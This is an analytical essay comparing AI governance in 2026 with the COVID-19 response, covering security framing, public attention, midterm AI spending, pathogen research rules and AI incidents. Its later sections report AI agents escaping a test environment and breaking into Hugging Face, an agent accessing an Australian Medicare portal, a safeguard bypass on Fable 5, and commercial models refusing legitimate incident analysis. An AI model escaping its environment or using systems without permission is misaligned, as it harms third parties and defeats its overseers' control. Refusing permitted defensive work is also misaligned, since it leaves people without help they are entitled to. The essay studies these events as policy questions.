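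Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as a reason to consider requiring companies to report such incidents. This requirement would help, but the government would still depend on companies to notice what their systems had done.

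### The case for treating AI as a security issue

In 2022 a commenter replying to Soares's essay on warning shots gave several reasons to expect governments to handle AI better than COVID-19. The commenter said that Washington saw AI as a national-security issue, especially with regard to China, and that AI was less partisan. Advanced AI could also threaten the existence of states, which governments usually take more seriously than a disease. The commenter suspected that policymakers had never cared much about preventing a pandemic. If they did care about AI, they might listen to experts and make a real effort.

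This argument concerns motive as well as competence, as with the superpowers' efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The commenter added that governments might already know how to do some of what AI policy requires. Sanctions against China, for example, follow an existing template.

Treating an issue as a national-security threat could help in at least four ways. Legislatures usually fund defence more generously than regulation. Security laws let officials act quickly, as they did with the first chip controls. Secrecy rules let companies and intelligence agencies share information they would not publish. And the two American parties agree more often about China than about public health, so a policy might outlast a change of president.

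Another commenter doubted that any of this would make AI safer, because an American government determined to beat China might build an uncontrollable system first and accept that danger to stay ahead. On this view, treating AI as a weapon leads to the opposite policies from treating it as a hazard.

### COVID-19 was a security issue too

The first difficulty for the hopeful view is that governments also treated the pandemic as a security threat. Magcamit and Chinudomsub describe how British leaders did so. In March 2020 Boris Johnson said that his government had to "act like any wartime government". Britain's national security strategies of 2010 and 2015 had already ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious risks to the country. Yet a decade after the first of these, Britain still had too little protective equipment and no system for large-scale testing.

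Trump called himself a wartime president that same month. Reuters reported that the White House had ordered health officials to hold top-level coronavirus meetings in classified settings, which kept out some experts who lacked security clearances. If the report was right, secrecy made the response worse when officials urgently needed advice.

The military also contributed a good deal. An army general, Gustave Perna, ran the logistics of Operation Warp Speed, and the Pentagon's research agency had funded Moderna's vaccine technology in 2013, when few people had heard of it. Moving supplies and funding speculative technology are both things that armed forces do often.

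An earlier episode supports the sceptical commenter more directly. After someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in 2001, yearly federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion to several billion. Some of it paid for useful vaccines and drugs, but much went into research on dangerous pathogens. High-security laboratories multiplied so fast that in 2009 congressional auditors found that no agency was responsible for tracking them all. The FBI concluded that the anthrax had come from a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

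Unlike COVID-19, frontier AI involves a foreign rival, China, which American officials have spent years preparing to confront. The prospect of a foreign enemy may move a government to act in a way that a natural hazard does not. But it also makes racing to build more powerful AI attractive, an incentive with no equivalent in a pandemic.

### What the framing has changed so far

The effect on safety funding has been modest. IFP reports that the president's 2027 budget requests $27 million for CAISI, a large increase but only enough for the minimal version of the office. The request predates the alarm over Mythos. Meanwhile, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, calls for new high-security computing centres and faster purchases of AI for the military and intelligence agencies, as far as funding allows.

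National-security framing has greatly affected the government's authority over AI models. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newly launched models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national-security powers but gave no details of its concerns, according to iClarified's *US Government Forces Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to DW, Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access.

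The order had come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which treated access by a foreigner as an export. The government withdrew it after 18 days in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with new safeguards from Anthropic that blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to a less capable model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

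No rulemaking or licensing process described so far could have acted as fast. Soares and Krakovna expected governments to hesitate when a warning was ambiguous, but in this case a government took a popular product off the market within days of its release. However, Anthropic had no published standard to meet and, at first, no stated objection to answer. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company accepting that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in the matter, but without stated reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a good decision or a false refusal.

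Model testing has already become more secretive. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as security concerns grew. Senator Budd's letter responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. He supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside it and publish where possible. He noted that CAISI's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

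There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a power grid would help attackers. But the United States discovered through openness that the CDC's test did not work. Public laboratories tried the kits, saw the wrong results and reported them within days. If the NSA's classified tests have a flaw, very few people will be able to find it.

Members of both parties have backed tougher chip controls and bills on testing frontier models, whereas masks and vaccines soon divided Americans by party. But the parties have so far agreed most strongly on denying technology to China, and Congress has not yet passed any law limiting what American developers may build.

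### Restraint or racing?

American policy documents from 2025 and 2026 give some indication of which way the security framing pushes.

| Measure | Binding limit on developers | How it favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | Aims at American AI dominance |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | None, and it disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing | Seeks rapid deployment |
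| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Only on those that supply security agencies | Wants frontier models in use "without delay" |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Yes, for 18 days | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None yet | Must keep America in the lead |
| Justice Department task force, October 2026 | None | Supports innovation "without burdensome regulation" |

The June executive order is the clearest case. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, calls the final order a scaled-back version. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Either way, the final scheme was voluntary.

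NSPM-11 is more mixed. It directs security agencies to buy only AI that is reliable, steerable and controllable, and to fund research into those qualities. The Pentagon is a large customer, so this could improve the models everyone uses. But the memorandum also states that no company should be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault in such a system could not simply switch the system off. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

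Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives civil liberties only "lip service." The concern with speed predates Trump's memorandum. AGORA's entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* shows that the official title of the Biden memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, listed American leadership in AI first, ahead of safety. Biden's memorandum tried to advance both, and Trump's kept the part about leadership more fully than the rest.

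The choice of Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October, supports the same conclusion. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission before he became an intelligence chief, and he has said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". But The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports his view that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The force did commission a study of AI risks, including the control of models, and its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents. Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

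The Justice Department's task force mostly focuses on external threats. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its targets are foreign states, international criminals, and people or companies that use AI to break the law.

Counting documents understates the case for restraint, because the order of 12 June restricted a frontier model more than all the other documents combined. The order barred foreigners, and Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities. From the outside, the government seemed concerned about who could get a powerful tool, but a system that its own developer could not control would be just as dangerous if only Americans used it.

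As the commenter of 2022 predicted, the security framing made governments act, and they mostly acted in the direction the sceptic expected. The framing works best against dangers that look like familiar threats, such as a hacking tool in foreign hands or a shipment of chips to China. It helps much less against the danger that most worries Soares and Krakovna, an American system that escapes American control, because to a security official, slowing that system down looks like helping the other side.

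## What happens to policy as public attention rises and fades?

Security officials can act on AI while most voters aren't thinking about it, but elected politicians care a great deal about what voters notice. Political salience is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue. The salience of pandemics was very low in the years before COVID-19 and extremely high in the spring of 2020, so governments' record on disease includes periods of both low and high salience.

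### Loud politics and quiet politics

Intense public attention brings money and authority. Twelve days after President Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. Attention also brings haste. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes cost $100 billion to $135 billion. The unanimity did not last. In an August 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 82 percent of Joe Biden's supporters said the outbreak was very important to their choice for president, compared with 39 percent of Trump's.

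When few people are watching, organised interests have more influence. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper called this "quiet politics" in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compared hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they understood the subject better than legislators and had access to the committees that worked out the details. They had more trouble protecting executive pay, which made headlines. The late amendments that narrowed California's whistleblower protections for AI workers are a good example of quiet politics.

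Attention also tends to come after the damage. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending before one, even though $1 of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. It is easier for people to credit politicians for relief they receive than for a flood that never reaches their homes. Politicians therefore have a reason to spend too little on prevention.

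Later research disputes part of this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study which found that voters value preparedness more than legislators think. Washington University in St. Louis (WashU 2021) describes work by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that attributed opposition to preparedness spending to poor information about its advantages rather than to a lack of personal experience of disasters. These findings are compatible with the earlier one if voters favour prevention when surveyed but don't think of it on election day. They are less encouraging about warning shots, which give people experience of a disaster. If experience does little by itself, somebody still has to explain what prevention would achieve.

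### How much attention did COVID-19 and AI get?

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The question is a good measure of public attention because people supply their own answers. In April 2020, 45 percent named the coronavirus. By early June, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, 20 percent did, although the epidemic was far from over.

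Polls on AI mostly measure people's opinions of it rather than how much attention they pay to it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, a view a person can hold without giving the subject much thought. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, but it does not name the pollster.

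| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April 2020 | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | Coronavirus: 45% |
| Gallup, June 2020 | Same question | Coronavirus: 20% |
| Pew, August 2020 | How important is each issue to your vote for president? | Coronavirus "very important": 62% |
| National exit poll, November 2020 | Which of five issues mattered most to your vote? | Coronavirus: 17% |
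| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI harm or help society more? (exact wording not reported) | Harm: two-thirds |
| Unnamed exit poll, November 2026 | How much did AI and data centres affect your decision? (exact wording not reported) | "Crucial" or "a major factor": 56% |

The similar percentages for AI (56) and for the coronavirus in Pew's poll (62) don't show that voters gave the two issues similar priority, because both questions let people call every issue important. The AI question also covered data centres, which many voters dislike for local reasons. Shortly before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), said that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, though it did not name a poll. Most likely, AI was one prominent issue among many in 2026, while COVID-19 drew attention away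 from almost every other issue for a few months in 2020.

Moderate, lasting attention may suit AI governance better than a short burst, because rulemaking can easily take 18 months. Public attention to COVID-19 fell by more than half in two months.

### AI in the elections of November 2026

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 campaign. Super PACs may spend unlimited money on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter rules and is funded in part by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei.

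According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one of its biggest gambles, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

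Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for the House. The group spent $8 million opposing him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the victory also drew attention to the cause Leading the Future opposed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's money had made AI a more visible issue for voters, and Bores said the same.

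The AI industry benefits when the public pays little attention to AI policy, but its super PACs had drawn attention to the subject. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the super PACs changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million. Bot Mutiny also repeats The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

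Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points to winning Democrats in Texas and Ohio who had campaigned on the issue. It also describes a strong national swing against Republicans, so it is hard to know how many of these candidates would have won anyway.

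Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which shows that the public can get results quickly when it cares. But the votes do little to govern frontier AI, because a company can train the same model somewhere else. This fits Shah's worry that governments would act on AI without addressing the risk of catastrophe.

AI has not yet divided voters by party as the pandemic did. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The parties' politicians and donors are further apart. Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in 2026, while Andreessen and his business partner gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. But Public First backed some Republicans, and Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, supported state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2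 million to help him. If Republican voters come to see AI rules as a Democratic cause, the issue could divide voters by party, as masks did.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI money. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, and they also need the president's signature, so opponents can block a bill at either stage. The election has probably made hearings and investigations more likely than a new law.

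### Readiness before 2020

Krakovna's comparison of a slow AI takeoff with pandemic readiness before 2020 is a good one, because pandemic prevention resembles today's AI governance. Both require governments to pay now to avoid a disaster that may be years away, and both consist largely of rules, standards and budgets that few voters keep track of.

The American mask supply shows how preparation can fail. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the federal government distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile, and it never replaced most of them. By early 2020 the stockpile held only about 12 million, which contributed to the shortage that led officials to discourage the public from buying masks. Successive governments had ten years to restock a cheap product, with no emergency forcing difficult decisions, but they always put other spending first.

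South Korea did better after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, which infected 186 people and killed 38 there. The country changed its law so that regulators could quickly authorise unapproved tests in an emergency, and they used that power in early February 2020. The MERS outbreak was tiny compared with COVID-19 and held public attention only briefly, but it led to a permanent legal power that did not depend on continued attention.

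In the discussion under Krakovna's essay, another participant doubted that AI would go unnoticed in the same way. They argued that in a slow takeoff, AI would do a lot of economic work before it became dangerous, so its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna agreed about the economic effects but did not think they would make people expect much more powerful systems. If every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would take the risks more seriously, but others would say their own robot was not trying to take over the world.

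The 2026 campaign gives some support to both of them. Voters noticed AI without a great catastrophe, whereas pandemic prevention never got that much attention between outbreaks. But much of their attention went to visible effects such as data centres, jobs and electricity bills. Less went to systems that could escape human control, though Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of extinction in his victory speech.

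### The $30 billion

In March 2021 President Biden proposed spending $30 billion over four years to prepare for future pandemics. The proposal later became part of his Build Back Better programme and shrank in negotiations. The Inflation Reduction Act, the smaller law that Congress passed in August 2022 instead of Build Back Better, contained no pandemic preparedness fund.

Congress provided about $4.6 trillion to deal with COVID-19 and its economic effects, roughly 150 times the $30 billion it declined to spend on preparing for the next pandemic. Counting only federal spending, and not deaths, the $30 billion would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of one equally expensive pandemic by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

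A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay suggested that advocates had done too little to build public support for the funding. The commenter thought they had enough contacts in the administration to get it proposed but not enough power to protect it from competing interests. Peter (2025), in *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning*, asked why the pandemic had not led to more prevention. David Manheim, who works on biological risk, replied that global health security organisations had concentrated on stopping the spread and only began to look beyond COVID-19 around mid-2021. By then public attention was already falling.

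The effort had some success. In December 2022, two months after Soares published his essay, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. But an office is easier to neglect than a stockpile, and the Trump administration left this one largely unstaffed in 2025.

### What happened to gain-of-function research

Scientists do gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The danger is that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a meeting that helped start the modern dispute, where US government advisers had to decide whether scientists should publish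 papers on making bird flu spread between mammals.

Soares, who treated a ban on this research as a test for AI, judged in October 2022 that advocates had achieved almost nothing. One reader said that policy takes forever and asked whether he would change his mind if governments restricted the research within a year.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued rules that required special review for more studies of risky pathogens. COVID-19 had prompted the rules, but they were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They were due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), but Trump signed an executive order on this research the day before, and the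 rules never took full effect.

The halt on federal funding would last until the government had a new policy. Trump allowed 120 days to write one, and it took more than fourteen months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets two conditions for research to count as dangerous. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

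- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- helping it to survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. If a project might meet them, an independent body must review it first. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years. In the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, the agency's director called the policy the first explicit ban.

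Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and laboratories have until 16 January 2027 to put their own procedures in place. It was unclear in early December whether the agencies had met their deadlines. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review body exist.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of these projects may have been stopped unnecessarily. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he thinks the policy could turn out "too permissive" or "too restrictive" depending on how agencies apply it.

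Other prevention work has continued with little publicity. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing laboratory safety guidelines that date back nearly 50 years and accepted comments until 19 October (*Request for Comment*, 2026). According to a *Science* report listed by the Homeland Security News Wire, the United States has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise".

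International progress has been slower. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. It covers surveillance, supplies and cooperation but does not ban gain-of-function research. Negotiators left the hardest part to an annex, under which countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines and drugs. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The annex was due in May 2026, but countries do not appear to have settled it by December. The United States has also left the WHO.

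Soares had also predicted that governments would not build permanent systems for making vaccines quickly. The United States moved away from doing so in August 2025, when its health department began to wind down nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed fastest in 2020.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide ban on gain-of-function research | None |
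| US federal funding | Banned, but the permanent system is incomplete |
| Privately funded research in the US | No ban; would need a new law |
| Permanent capacity to make vaccines quickly | US cut mRNA projects in 2025 |
| $30 billion for US preparedness | Dropped by August 2022 |
| WHO pandemic agreement | Adopted, but not open for signature |

### Does Soares's test still hold?

The American ban weakens the test somewhat. "Approximately nothing" is no longer accurate, since two administrations from different parties tightened the rules within three years of Soares's essay. He may have judged the result too early. Another commenter on the essay cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, gain the power to negotiate drug prices, and said that activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a significant reform. Counted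 from the start of the pandemic, that period would end between 2026 and 2030.

But the ban is weaker evidence of advocates' influence than of the influence of party politics. Lipsitch and others had argued for tighter controls for more than a decade, but the outright ban came from a president whose party widely suspected that such research had caused the pandemic. Partisan suspicion can produce a strong rule quickly, but it does not reliably produce a well-designed one. A later president could also reverse the ban, because Congress did not write it into law.

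The policy's legal basis matters even more for AI. The policy attaches conditions to federal grants, which most American pathogen laboratories need. Frontier AI companies don't depend on research grants, so a government that wants to stop them from doing something usually has to pass a law. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy that ending privately funded gain-of-function research would also require a law, a passage the law firm Jones Day (2026) highlighted in November. Nobody has solved the problem of governing this privately funded research, which is the part of pathogen policy that most resembles AI.

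Soares's point that AI has far larger commercial interests behind it than gain-of-function research also remains strong. The 2026 elections complicate this a little, because some of the industry's wealth funded groups focused on AI safety. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that these groups were far behind the industry in fundraising, but by NDTV Profit's figures, the safety-focused Public First ended up spending more than the industry-backed Leading the Future. Much of the safety groups' funding depends on a few people connected with one AI company, who may not support every limit Soares would want.

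The British commenter who found pandemic policy easy to influence had written a paper in 2020 on how governments should manage risks. The work went much better than expected, and the government seemed willing to improve. In 2023 Britain published a new biological security strategy backed by about £1.5 billion a year, though this does not show that the commenter or any other particular person caused it. The commenter suggested that the contrast with Soares's experience might be due to luck, a country that was easier to influence, better methods, or American advocates not having tried very hard.

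Culpepper's work suggests that when few people are paying attention to an issue, anyone who brings policymakers a well-informed proposal has a good chance of success. In Britain in 2020, almost nobody else was talking to policymakers about the next pandemic, but an expert who tries the same thing with AI policy will find that the companies' lobbyists are already talking to them.

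## What happens when AI governance becomes emergency response?

The main reason to think the pandemic is a poor guide to AI governance is that laws and licensing systems take months or years to produce. But in the summer of 2026, companies and officials had to respond to AI incidents within days and sometimes hours. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered real organisations' computers without permission, and the US government forced a new model off the market three days after its release. As in early 2020, people had to notice a problem, tell whoever could act on it, and decide what to do before they had all the facts.

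### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* sets out much of the sequence below.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Detected the attack and ended it two days later |
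| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 16 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face about the attack, apparently unaware of its own part in it |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Identified a related attack and began to cancel the affected credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learned that it already had, and realised the two incidents were the same |
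| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its own models were responsible |
| 27–30 July | Hugging Face | Published a detailed reconstruction and corrected parts of its account |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers | Published their reports |

According to Willison's chronology, OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, so most of its delay in telling Hugging Face was a failure to notice. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* wrongly suggests that OpenAI withheld what it knew. The failure to notice is still worrying, because OpenAI needed another week to identify the agents as its own after Hugging Face had detected the attack. The Wall Street Journal, which Tom's Hardware cites, reported that the agents had apparently spent several days loose on the internet before anybody intervened.

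The companies did most of the emergency work themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, since Hugging Face's chief executive did not believe OpenAI had meant any harm. A criminal complaint is poorly suited to reporting an accident, but Hugging Face had no obvious alternative.

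OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the following week, when OpenAI was working out that its agents were responsible. That week matters most to an emergency planner because examining it would show how early OpenAI could have known.

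### The Australian Medicare portal

News of a case in Australia took much longer to reach the government. In June an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health-insurance scheme. The government learned about it on 10 September, twelve weeks later, which is longer than the two months Shah considered too slow for COVID-19.

Either nobody noticed the access for most of that time, or somebody noticed and did not tell the government. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and a legal duty to report would help in the second. The new American state laws only partly address these problems. Their reporting deadlines start once a developer knows about an incident, and they require developers to report to state officials, not to the foreign government whose system an agent has entered.

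### Who ordered the suspension of Fable 5?

The US government's fastest intervention came a month before the attack on Hugging Face and concerned a model that nobody had shown to have caused harm. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, mainly against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around a safeguard and told Anthropic.

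*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government found out almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

Accounts of the next 24 hours conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes senior officials trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. One called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to The Standard's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*. But a source familiar with Anthropic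 told Nolan that the government had given no sign before the warning that it saw a security threat, and that the company then had 90 minutes to comply.

The Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June, signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter. The department uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and does not have to publish a rule first. The letter required a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use the two models, so Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

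Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds. A section of the 2018 export-control law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers thought several parts of this were new. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had earlier advised that remote use, as with rented chips, did not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce had restricted all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, under a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries.

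A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the action appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities", according to Duncan (2026). A month later, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had told Congress that no other departments had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

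### Was the order a mistake?

Evidence released since then suggests the order was a false refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes Katie Moussouris, apparently the only outside expert who had read Amazon's research, as saying that the finding "should never have triggered an export control". The researchers had asked the model to fix some code and then done several steps by hand.

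The officials did not have most of this evidence on 12 June. They had a credible company's warning about a model built on a system that its own developer had called dangerous. British ministers also had poor information in March 2020, and Hallett still criticised them for acting too late. Officials who act on incomplete information will sometimes be wrong. Thezvi thought the supposed bypass was not a bypass, but still believed that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and that the White House needs the power to demand it.

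A halt also does far less harm than a lockdown and is easier to undo, so it makes sense to order one on weaker evidence. The Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the whole order four days later. If the danger had been real, going 18 days without the models would have been well worth it.

That argument works only if such orders are rare. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, and that applying the same standard to all companies would stop almost all new releases. The original argument also doesn't account for the harm a halt can do to defenders, who were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software.

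### Comparing the steps with the pandemic's

| Step | Early pandemic | Hugging Face | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Slow, because of too few tests | By the victim | By a business partner |
| Disclosure | Patchy between laboratories and agencies | Public within days, but the cause took longer | To the cabinet within a day of Jassy's call |
| Authority to halt | Broad, and often used late | The companies acted themselves | Used within about a day, on a disputed legal basis |
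| Technical help | Public and private laboratories | Security firms and research groups | Amazon and government testers |
| Public communication | Sometimes too certain | Corrected as evidence arrived | Little official explanation |

Governments could not switch off the virus, but Anthropic stopped Fable on the day it received the order. Central control over a model helps only if people know which model to stop. For a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not who had done it, and OpenAI had not linked its records of its agents' behaviour to the attack. Public health officials in 2020 lacked tests at first, but once they had them, they could identify the virus without a company's private records.

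Hugging Face's responders had trouble getting technical help for a reason peculiar to AI. When they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the material looked like hacking, according to SecurityBrief UK. They instead used a Chinese model that they could run without those safeguards. The company advised others to choose a capable model and have it running on their own computers before an emergency, much as hospitals might stockpile masks before a pandemic.

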